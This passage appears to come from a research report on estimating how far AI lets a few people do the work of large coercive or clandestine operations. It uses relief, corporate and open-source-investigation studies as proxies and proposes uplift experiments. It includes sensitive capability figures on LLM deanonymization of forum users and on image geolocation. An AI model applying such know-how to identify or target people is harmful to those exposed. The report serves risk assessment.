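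It would be feasible to test whether AI helps relief planners as much as military planners. One DASH problem involved rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and relief planners face a similar problem when an airport closes. Researchers could give both groups the same map, time limit and AI system, and have outside experts score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. If the gain in viable plans were similar for both groups, they could reasonably use one labour-saving factor for this kind of planning.

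### What relief leaves out

Disaster relief reproduces the physical distribution and time pressure of coercive and clandestine operations better than the other proxies do, but most of the people around it want it to succeed. Authorities open roads, donors send money and residents help unload trucks. The same people would have reason to obstruct a coercive operation. Unlike a clandestine group, a relief agency can also share its information openly, as the United Nations did when it sent damage maps from Venezuela to other aid organizations.

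Disaster relief and coercive operations differ most in how errors are corrected. If a relief agency leaves a village off its list, the villagers will usually complain, which gives the agency fairly reliable information about its mistakes. People facing a coercive operation might stay silent or lie. An AI system that compares complaints with delivery records could therefore save many hours in relief work but few in a coercive operation. For the same reason, relief experiments on assessing need may overstate how much AI would help a coercive operation.

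Results for scheduling, stock records and routing are more likely to carry over to coercive and clandestine operations, because that work depends less on whether outsiders are friendly. But an earthquake doesn't adapt to a delivery plan as an opponent would. Relief workers in war zones do face people who might attack or rob them, though researchers couldn't safely run an experiment there. It is easier to include an opponent in a simulation.

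### Live operations, exercises and simulations

A live relief operation is the most realistic setting for testing AI, but also the hardest to justify. Researchers would have to withhold the AI system from some teams, and if the system helped, people might have gone without water or medical care as a result. This objection rules out such a trial in search and rescue when there is already good reason to think the system works.

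The objection to withholding a tool from some relief teams is weaker when the tool might do harm, since giving an untested system to every team also puts people at risk. If an agency can train only half its regional offices in a given year, choosing them at random would not reduce the number trained. The agency could also randomize access to the tool for work that isn't urgent, such as reconciling stock records after a disaster. But disasters differ, and it could take years to observe enough of them to compare results.

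In official exercises, nobody is harmed if the control group lacks AI, and real staff follow their usual procedures. In *Complexity Level of Virtual Simulation Scenarios for Command and Control Behaviors Assessment*, Polikarpus and Kasepalu analysed how 382 rescue commanders performed in virtual scenarios, including a chemical leak and a fire in a care home. Researchers could add AI to assessments like these, but they would be testing individual commanders. Full exercises with hundreds of people are too rare to supply many observations.

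Microworlds are cheap and easy to repeat with teams of different sizes, but they leave out physical work, which is the most valuable part of this proxy. In C3Fire, a participant moves a fire engine by dragging an icon, so nobody spends hours driving. A team that used AI well in such a game could appear to replace many people, even though the game never included the physical work those people would do.

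A better choice would be an exercise with real boxes. Teams could run a mock depot in a large hall for a day, with recipients at several tables, some wrong addresses and a road closure at noon. Judges would count correct deliveries and record everyone's hours. Ten teams of five with AI, plus ten unaided teams of each size (five, fifteen and thirty), would require 550 people. Paying them £12 an hour for eight hours would cost about £53,000. By the formula used earlier for election results, ten teams per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. That might be enough to show whether five people with AI come close to thirty without it, but a saving of a fifth, like the one in the invented operation, could easily go undetected.

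## Corporate operations

Companies offer more AI experiments and clearer headcounts than the other three proxies. Researchers can use a company's payroll records to count the people who did a job, whereas a campaign depends on volunteers who come and go, and a relief operation may last only a few weeks.

### The work of a large organization

When a factory needs a new pump, an engineer specifies it, a buyer compares suppliers, a manager approves the price, a warehouse worker checks the delivery, and a clerk pays the invoice after matching it to the order. The company divides the job partly because these people have different skills, and partly so that nobody can both order goods and pay for them.

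Any organization with hundreds of members must divide jobs, delegate decisions, check what people have done, pass information between departments, pay its members and buy supplies. The main argument for using a company as a proxy is that a coercive or clandestine operation of that size would have to do these things too.

A group of five would avoid most of a large department's handovers even without AI, because one person could both order a pump and pay for it. An experiment therefore needs both an unaided group of five and a large department for comparison.

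### One person with AI against a pair

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment run between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. Researchers randomly assigned people to work for a day alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together online. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as finding an idea for a new product. They came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

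| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. AI therefore roughly halved the person-days needed to reach a pair's standard in this kind of work. But without AI, pairs did only slightly better than individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair would beat a randomly chosen individual only about 57 per cent of the time.

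AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have brought. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. The company's executives had complained that it was hard to find time for both departments to meet. A person who can get the other department's view from AI may not need the meeting, but the experiment did not measure any time saved this way because everyone was given the same one day to work.

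AI did not help people judge their own ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people who used AI. The AI users' proposals were more than twice as long as those of people working alone without AI, which may have impressed the judges.

This result can't be extrapolated to organizations of hundreds of people. If one person with AI matches a pair, five people with AI can write five proposals as good as those of five pairs, but they haven't done the work of a ten-person organization, because the pairs never had to coordinate with one another. A pair has one working relationship to manage, while ten people have 45 possible ones and three hundred have 44,850. Most people in a three-hundred-person organization are also there because it has more work than a few people could finish in time, not to improve each other's ideas.

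### Four office tasks

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot trial of more ordinary work. Researchers recruited 500 people online and gave some of them a language model released in early 2025. Those with the model scored 25 per cent more points on average and 61 per cent more points per minute, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall in how long they took. The results varied by task.

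| Task | Quality with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | 23% higher | No clear change |
| Organizing and planning work | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | 42% less |

Only the last task gives a labour-saving factor directly. People using AI reached the same standard in 58 per cent of the time, a factor of 1.7. If an office spent a quarter of its hours on each task and AI saved no time on the other three, the recombination formula would give a factor of only 1.1 for the whole office. The true value could be higher, because people who do better work with AI might stop sooner and still meet the old standard.

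Points per minute is a poor substitute for a labour-saving factor. Scoring 10 points in 5 minutes gives the same rate as scoring 20 points in 10, but a company that needs a complete payroll can't use half of one, even if it took half the time.

The lack of a clear gain in planning matters, because a small group would need to plan well to do the work of a large organization. But the planning task was open-ended and harder to grade than the others, and the AI Security Institute calls all the results preliminary. In the Air Force experiments, the best AI tool produced viable plans about twice as often as people did, although its developers had prepared the problems for it.

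### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

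By the tenth month, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, an increase of 109 per cent. Some of this increase might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was an increase of 46 per cent. Two other methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases of 14 and 18 per cent. Neither was clearly different from zero, though both methods may understate an effect that grows with practice.

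Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain.

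Part of the company's gain thus came with less human checking. In an uplift experiment that measures only output, this part would count as labour saved by AI, even if the team had merely accepted a greater risk of error. Experimenters should set the standard of checking in advance or measure the errors that get through.

The company also didn't shrink. Its total output grew more than its output per developer, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by roughly half. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes a similar pattern at an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI raised productivity over eight months without reducing the work people had to do. Firms that want to grow have little reason to test how few people could do their old work, so their data can't directly show that minimum.

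AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A group that took over an existing institution would inherit old systems, so it might gain less from AI than one that started afresh. Even the 44 per cent figure comes from a company that He and colleagues consider unusually favourable to AI, because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

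### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This matching provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the study covers the whole process from writing code to publishing software.

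| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI coding tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The drop from 17.3 for lines of code to 1.3 for releases exaggerates how much is lost between writing code and releasing it. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI can write long code where short code would do. Each release may also contain more than it used to. The drop from 2.8 for commits to 1.3 for releases is more informative and still large.

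Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but their total use in the first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Apps also compete for users' limited time, so an app's success depends on its rivals as well as on the work behind it, much as a candidate's votes do in an election.

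### Why gains shrink

The developers' results fit a "weak-link" explanation. Software must pass through several stages, and people who work no faster than before hold up the later ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort in the next. This measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning not at all.

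A simple version of their model with two stages illustrates the effect. Let X be the amount of code arriving from the first stage, H the human effort available to review and release it, and Y the finished output, all equal to 1 before AI. Giving both inputs equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity,

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21 per cent, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26 per cent. Even unlimited code would add practically nothing more. Doubling output would take about 59 per cent more human effort, even with ten times as much code.

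The recombination formula gives a more optimistic answer. If writing and reviewing each take half the hours and AI makes writing ten times as fast, the labour-saving factor is 1.8. This is higher because the formula assumes that people who save time on writing can spend it on reviewing. That is often impossible in a company with separate departments but may be possible in a team of five where everyone does every job. Results from large companies may therefore understate what a small, flexible team could gain. MIT Sloan adds that the researchers expect AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks as it improves.

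Getting AI to work in an organization also takes labour. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) draws on interviews with managers about 51 successful AI deployments. The hardest problem in 77 per cent of them was redesigning processes, improving data or managing change, and 61 per cent followed at least one failure.

One of the companies, a logistics firm, had seven full-time employees processing over 100,000 invoices a year, which arrived by email, fax and phone. AI eventually took over the manual processing. But the company first had to clear out redundant invoice templates, and its experts reviewed thousands of the AI's outputs and explained every mistake, in addition to their normal work.

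Unlike a short operation, a company can spread preparation time over years. Suppose the preparation took 2,000 hours, an invented figure, and then saved all the work of seven people, or 280 hours a week. The company would make up the time in just over seven weeks. A two-week operation would save 560 hours, 1,440 fewer than it spent preparing.

AI replaces labour most readily when the work already comes in separate pieces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar they had spent on online labour marketplaces with about three cents of spending on AI. This ratio excludes the time their staff spend instructing the AI and checking its work. It is also unlikely to hold for a whole department, because companies can buy freelance jobs online only when the jobs need little coordination. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou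 and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, because firms that adopted it grew and needed more workers.

Gains from AI on individual tasks don't always shrink at the level of the whole organization. Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue in a theoretical paper that a small improvement in AI can raise productivity a lot if it makes reorganizing the whole job worthwhile. Start-ups are a good place to look for such jumps because they have fewer established routines to change.

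### Start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a field experiment with 515 start-ups. All received access to AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices. The first group found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 per cent lower, but their demand for labour did not change.

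The effect on revenue here was much larger than the effect on tasks. One explanation is that the firms chose better tasks or reorganized how the tasks fit together. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, one firm rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules.

Another possible explanation is that young firms often earn very little, so a few successes can nearly double their average revenue. One start-up in the study went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, and the largest gains were among the top tenth of firms. Revenue also depends on customers and prices, so a firm that earns 1.9 times as much has not necessarily done 1.9 times as much work.

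Since both groups had AI, the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it. An uplift experiment that gives teams an AI system and has them begin the task immediately could therefore miss much of the benefit. Researchers could first let some teams study examples and reorganize, though the unaided teams would need the same amount of preparation.

A much larger study suggests that AI has not yet let start-ups do without most of their staff. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups with an average of 11 employees through 2025. They estimate that a firm in which AI could affect every task cut employment by 8 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, mainly among junior staff and those who carried out others' plans. AI could affect 31 per cent of tasks in the average start-up. If job losses are proportional to that share,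 the average start-up lost about 2.5 per cent of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one job.

The more exposed firms were also more likely to have high sales per employee, so bad business alone does not explain why they shrank. However, the study is observational, and most of its data predate the coding agents of 2026. The typical start-up was far from the billion-dollar company with one employee that technology executives have speculated about, and even further from a business run wholly by AI agents.

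### What a company gets from the society around it

A factory buying a pump can choose from a public catalogue, sign a contract, pay through a bank and sue if the pump never arrives. It can advertise openly for a purchasing agent or an accounts clerk and check their references. A company therefore relies on courts, banks and strangers' willingness to deal with a registered firm for much of its coordination, and its own employees do almost none of that work.

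A clandestine group has to do without the open hiring, banking and courts that a company relies on, or replace them with its own work. It must find people it can trust, move money without attracting attention and settle disputes itself. Suppose AI reduces a company's office work from 1,000 hours to 250, a factor of 4. If a clandestine group needs another 1,000 hours of vetting and personal supervision that AI can't shorten, its total falls from 2,000 hours to 1,250, a factor of 1.6. A company's payroll records don't show how much extra work a clandestine group would need.

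Historical research shows that clandestine groups have a lot of ordinary office work. *The terrorist's dilemma*, by the political scientist Shapiro, examines how such groups supervise and discipline their members, and how this exposes them to governments. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, who reported spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. It also describes how leaders of al Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters.

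Shapiro argues that these leaders face the same problem as managers at Walmart, who also need to know what their people are doing and get them to follow instructions. But Walmart can use formal legal procedures against an unruly employee or a defaulting supplier. David Ervine, a former member of a Northern Irish paramilitary group, told Shapiro that the group's leaders had left some damaging acts unpunished because they needed to keep their members' support.

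In a review of Shapiro's book, Marone (2014) describes two trade-offs. Greater secrecy makes it harder for leaders to ensure that members spend money properly and harder to control what they do. Shapiro's evidence includes 108 memoirs by people from 40 groups and a set of captured documents. Neither is a random sample, but he argues that memoirs are more likely to leave out dull administrative details than to exaggerate them.

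This evidence supports using a company as a proxy for record-keeping, pay and supervision. It is less clear whether AI would save a clandestine group more or less labour than it would save a company. The group might avoid using AI for its accounts because investigators could find any record it keeps. But each person AI replaced would be one fewer to pay, supervise and trust, which matters more to a clandestine group than to a company.

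Marone also notes an exception. In the late 1970s, the Provisional IRA reorganized and became more secure and efficient without losing much control over its members. Shapiro attributes this partly to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare, but Marone doubts that he has shown this. AI might be another such technology. Company data can't show whether it is, because companies rarely have to hide their own existence.

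A coercive group that already controls a ministry has the ministry's payroll, bank accounts, suppliers and legal authority, so a company is a much closer proxy for it than for a clandestine group. This matters because Forethought expects the danger to come mainly from people who already hold high office or run AI companies.

### Rules that slow a company down

Companies must also follow rules that a coercive group might ignore. In the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied, resistance came most often from staff functions such as legal, human resources, risk and compliance (35 per cent), ahead of the employees who would use the system (23 per cent). A group that ignored privacy and employment law could dismiss many of the staff functions' objections and introduce AI faster than a company could.

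It could also let AI act with less supervision. The median productivity gain was 71 per cent where AI handled at least 80 per cent of the work by itself and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30 per cent where people had to approve the AI's work. Pereira and colleagues warn that the two arrangements may have involved different kinds of tasks, so removing approvals might not produce the higher gain.

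Some checks are useful even to a group that doesn't care about the law. An audit can reveal that someone is stealing from the group, and a second reader can catch a mistake that would have exposed it. A coercive group might tolerate errors that hurt outsiders but not errors that endanger itself. Company experiments would therefore tend to understate AI's benefit for work where mistakes hurt outsiders, but they are no reason to expect an extra benefit where mistakes endanger the group.

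### Experiments inside companies

Researchers who randomize AI access among individual employees will miss much of how AI affects the organization. Employees with AI may produce more, but their colleagues may have to spend time reviewing the extra output. A better design randomizes whole offices that do the same job, such as a firm's regional purchasing departments, and records the hours per correctly completed order, including preparation and checking. Researchers can also randomize whole firms, as the start-up experiment did. With 515 firms in two equal groups, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations.

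Researchers could replay old work, since a company is unlikely to cut a department from fifty people to five for an experiment. Teams of five, some with AI and some without, would receive a month of purchase requests, invoices and payroll queries that a department of fifty had already handled, with personal details removed. Actors could play the suppliers and employees who have to answer questions. Judges would compare each team's hours and number of correct payments with the department's records. They would first need to check those records for mistakes, so that a team doesn't lose points for correcting one.

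## Open-source investigations

An open-source investigation team establishes facts about strangers from material that anyone can look up or buy, unlike a company, which already has records about its own staff and suppliers. A coercive group might want the same kind of facts about its opponents. Of the four proxies, this one is closest in content to the target operations, so it is also the most likely to hurt somebody.

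### The stages of an investigation

taz's *Misstrauen in die Medien abbauen*, an article in a German newspaper, traces the method to the intelligence services, though journalists have the opposite aim of making facts public. Bellingcat, an investigative group that began in 2014, became well known for its work on the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine that year. It used residents' Facebook posts, satellite images and more than 200 profiles of Russian soldiers to show that the missile launcher was Russian, and it posted every step of its research online.

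| Stage | What investigators do | Resemblance to an intelligence or surveillance service |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gather posts, images and public records | Partial, because a service can also intercept messages and demand private records |
| Sorting | Remove duplicates and group material by event | Very close |
| Locating | Work out where and when someone took a picture | Very close |
| Identifying | Establish who appears in the material or who wrote it | Very close, and the most dangerous stage for the person concerned |
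| Verifying | Compare sources and look for fakes | Close, though a service can also ask informants |
| Writing up | Publish the evidence so that readers can check it | Slight, because a service reports to a few people in private |

The World's *New Bellingcat investigation sheds light on civilian deaths in Mali's drone war* (2026) describes how Bellingcat examined a drone strike near Timbuktu that Malian state television had presented as a precise attack on a truck carrying supplies for terrorists. Bellingcat researcher Sebastian Vandermeersch noticed that local news sources often contradicted such reports. His team established where people had filmed the aftermath and saw that some of the dead appeared not to have been in the truck. For another strike, the team relied on testimony that its partner Jeune Afrique had obtained from a man who lost his parents.

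The same public material can help people plan violence. In The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026), Vandermeersch explains that Google Maps labels sensitive buildings on American bases in the Middle East, often because soldiers have reviewed them. He says this could help an attacker predict where people will be, although Iran, which has struck such bases, certainly had other sources.

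### Locating and verifying images

In June 2025, Bellingcat asked 20 AI models where its staff had taken 25 holiday photos, and compared the answers with those from Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article, reports that Google's AI Mode did best. It was the only model to identify the beach at Noordwijk, a Dutch resort, while GPT-5's more powerful versions placed it in France. GPT-5 also did worse overall than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. Most of the models invented an answer at some point.

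On a set of images called GeoBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city 79 per cent of the time and GPT-5 67 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*. GeoVista, a smaller open model, scored 73 per cent overall but only 45 per cent on satellite images. Georgia Tech (2026) compared AI models with champions of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level photo was taken. The models were almost as good at finding the place but weak at explaining their reasons, which investigators need so that others can check the answer. Bellingcat's results and the GeoBench figures are for 2025 models, and later ones may well be better.

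Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The job is the same but quicker, and someone still has to check the result. Checking can take up much of the time saved. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to locate an image by hand. With AI, they need one minute to get a suggestion and 14 to check it. If the suggestion is always right, the labour-saving factor is 4. If it is wrong for one image in three and the person then has to start again by hand, the average time is 35 minutes and the factor falls to 1.7.

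The 60-minute figure is invented, because investigators seldom publish their hours. *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images*, published by E-International Relations, describes months of locating and tagging pictures by hand, but a baseline for an experiment would need a proper log of hours.

Knowing where a picture was taken doesn't establish what happened there. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* found that models were better at identifying a photo's location than its date, and better at the date than the photographer. One mistake often led to others. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* (OSINT is open-source intelligence) describes drone footage, published by a Russian channel in July 2026, of a soldier with a flag in a Ukrainian settlement. Analysts confirmed the location but concluded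 that the soldier had probably been added with AI, because he appeared to be three metres wide and then vanished. Fakes like this make more work for every team, whether or not it uses AI, so records of older investigations probably understate how long verification now takes.

### Identifying people and compiling files

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI can work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts. They used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. It declined to name anyone in nearly all the other cases. Each search cost between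 $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues caution that these people were probably easier to identify than most anonymous users. In two smaller groups from the discussion site Reddit, the agent identified between 25 and 52 per cent of the users, and between 72 and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. They argue that AI is no more capable than a skilled investigator but far cheaper. They say the work would take an investigator hours, though they did not time one.

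The 90 per cent also depends on everyone in the test being findable. Let π be the share of people whom the agent could in principle identify, t the share of those whom it names correctly, m the share whom it names wrongly, and f the share of unfindable people to whom it gives any name at all. Then

$$\text{share of names that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the test, π was 1, t was 0.67 and m was 0.07. Suppose instead that only 100 people in a group of 1,000 were findable, and that the agent gave names to 7 per cent of the rest. It would name 67 people correctly and 70 wrongly, so about half its names would be wrong. It could avoid this by answering only when it was very confident. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories in two and used AI to match the halves. They found that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, AI could match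 at least 9 per cent of the findable profiles with 90 per cent of its answers correct.

A newspaper couldn't publish a list with half the names wrong, but a coercive group that tolerated errors harmful to outsiders might still use it.

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawful version of compiling files on people. A research centre in Chicago has to report on the later careers of scholars it has supported. An AI agent searched databases and the web for information on ten of them and produced 507 findings. Two staff members each checked every finding, and both kept 81.7 per cent of them, sometimes after corrections. Most of the rest had poor sources, exaggerated the scholar's part in something or described ordinary activity as an achievement.

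Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per scholar, while staff estimated that assembling a file by hand would take 15 hours. That is a 64-fold reduction in time, slightly more than the 60-fold reduction five people would need to do the work of three hundred. Counting both reviewers lowers it to 32-fold, and using the roughly nine hours that a similar profile took at another centre would lower it further, to 19-fold. None of these figures includes the time spent building the agent. The scholars also had no reason to hide, and the centre already knew their names and grants. The reviewers judged only what the agent had found, so nobody knows how much it missed.

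Arvan and colleagues also compared the agent with two human searchers. For five scholars, a person without AI and the agent each found 82 per cent of the known profile pages. For the other five, a person using an AI chat assistant found 85 per cent and the agent found 76 per cent. The two people searched for different scholars, so the gap between 82 and 85 per cent doesn't measure uplift.

### Comparisons with and without AI

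*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no common test for comparing systems. More than twenty of the studies name fabricated information as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. That study found a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. Most of the research covers collection and analysis, with little on verification.

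The review also describes how results vary with the choice of test. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91 per cent and human experts averaged 72 per cent. In a test based on analysts' work, however, no model met the analysts' standard for describing complex attackers or writing reports.

Controlled experiments with people are rare. In one that used realistic military intelligence tasks, participants with AI tools for searching, summarizing and picking out names produced better assessments under time pressure than a control group. This is evidence of uplift, but it does not establish by what factor the tools reduced labour.

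A trial by Avon and Somerset Police in Britain produced a far more dramatic figure. According to The Independent, the force used an AI tool called Söze to review the evidence in 27 complex cases in about 30 hours, which would supposedly have taken people 81 years. No detectives did the same review for comparison, and the figures don't show how long people would need to check the tool's findings. The cases also involved closed police files. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* describes a planned study meant to produce standard measures for later evaluations.

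Nobody appears to have compared investigation teams of different sizes with and without AI. Two contests that predate the current generation of AI suggest ways to score such a comparison.

### The Network Challenge

In December 2009, the US military research agency DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in parks and other visible places across the United States (DARPA, 2010). The first team to report all ten locations would win $40,000. More than 4,000 groups registered, and they had up to nine days to find the balloons (Moseman, *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt*). A handful of researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won on the first day. DARPA's *Red balloon challenge* page now lists their time as under seven hours, but the agency's director originally said it was under nine (Government Technology, *MIT Team Wins DARPA Network Challenge*).

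The team offered $2,000 to the first person who reported a balloon, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on, as the MIT Alumni Association explains. Because each payment is half the one before, the total for one balloon can never exceed

$$2{,}000 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 4{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

The prize would therefore cover the rewards for all ten balloons, however many people forwarded the invitation. The offer also gave people who lived far from any balloon a reason to invite others. MIT News reports that 5,000 people joined within two days, though other accounts give 4,400 or 4,600.

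Some people tried to mislead the teams with false reports and doctored photos, according to DARPA (2011). Fifty-eight teams found at least two balloons, and 19 found more than five. An uplift experiment could likewise count the targets each team finds.

The DARPA Network Challenge shows that a very small group could recruit thousands of helpers quickly, but it doesn't show that the group could have managed without them. AI might have helped the MIT team answer volunteers and reject fake photos, but someone still had to see each balloon. A coercive group that needed thousands of helpers would be vulnerable, since any of them could refuse or report it.

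### The Tag Challenge

In the Tag Challenge of 31 March 2012, teams had to find and photograph five actors playing thieves in Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. The organizers released a single picture of each actor at eight in the morning local time, and the actors followed planned routes in public for 12 hours. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) describe in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* how their team won by finding three of the five. No team member lived in any of the cities, so they recruited helpers online with chained rewards like those in the balloon contest.

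They also studied how news of the contest spread on Twitter. By the end, about 70 per cent of messages mentioned a particular user, and about 65 per cent of those users were in one of the five target cities, so roughly 46 per cent of messages reached a target city this way. In a simulation where people passed messages on without aiming at those cities, 5 per cent of messages reached them. People seem to have considered who could help, even when time was short. But mentioning someone doesn't prove they agreed to search, and the simulation used airline routes as a stand-in for friendships.

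Finding someone in hiding would be harder than finding these actors, who had agreed to walk around in public. The teams also had two months to recruit helpers. Still, this is a good model for an uplift experiment because the targets consent and the outcome is easy to check. Researchers could repeat it, give AI to randomly chosen teams, and record the helpers' hours as well as each team's own. Otherwise, a team of five that recruited a thousand helpers would seem to have done all the work itself. The actors would also need a way to confirm who they were, so that searchers didn't follow strangers who looked like them.

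### The Panama Papers

Both contests relied on publicity, but a large investigation can also stay confidential until publication. In 2015, an anonymous source began giving the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung internal files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. More than 370 reporters in nearly 80 countries worked on the 11.5 million documents for about a year before publishing the first stories in April 2016.

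The Panama Papers investigation used leaked files rather than open sources, but much of the work was the same. Reporters had to sort the documents, identify the people in them and verify what they found. The project also shows that hundreds of people can keep a secret for a year when they want the same result and would all lose if anyone published early. The reporters could talk to editors and lawyers, and their work was legal in many of the countries involved. A coercive operation with reluctant members would have more trouble keeping its plans secret.

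The number of reporters is a poor measure of the work, since many of them had other stories to cover. Spending one minute on each document would have taken about 192,000 hours, or 110 people working for a year. Reporters avoided most of that reading by using search software, so the control group in an uplift experiment should have search software too.

### What public material can't supply

Even a large reporting team can't open a bank's records, arrest anyone, make someone answer a question, or infiltrate an organization as a secret service can. Software also can't access some public material. The agent that Arvan and colleagues tested could not use subscription news archives or sites that block automated access, such as LinkedIn.

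A Ukrainian journalist writing in taz's *Open Source Technologie im Ukrainekrieg* (2026) insists that open-source work also needs documents and human sources. Her newsroom was able to identify a Russian soldier and his wife from a phone call only because Ukraine's security service had intercepted and published the call. Finding a person also doesn't give anyone control over that person. A court later convicted the wife, and she can't safely leave Russia because of an international arrest warrant, but Ukraine doesn't have her in custody.

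Results for sorting documents and locating images are the most likely to carry over to coercive and clandestine operations, because the work is nearly the same. Results for identifying people could understate the labour AI would save a group that already controls a ministry, since the ministry's tax files and identity registers would make the search easier. They could overstate the savings for a clandestine group whose opponents are careful about what they post. Open-source investigations don't involve guarding, threatening or detaining people, so they can't be used to estimate how much labour AI would save on those tasks.

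### Solved cases and real people

Experiments can use published investigations because researchers already know the answers, but the AI may have access to those answers too. A model trained on Bellingcat's article about a photo can give the right location without examining the photo, and a model with web search can find the article. Bellingcat dropped five of its 25 photos from the second test because it had already published them.

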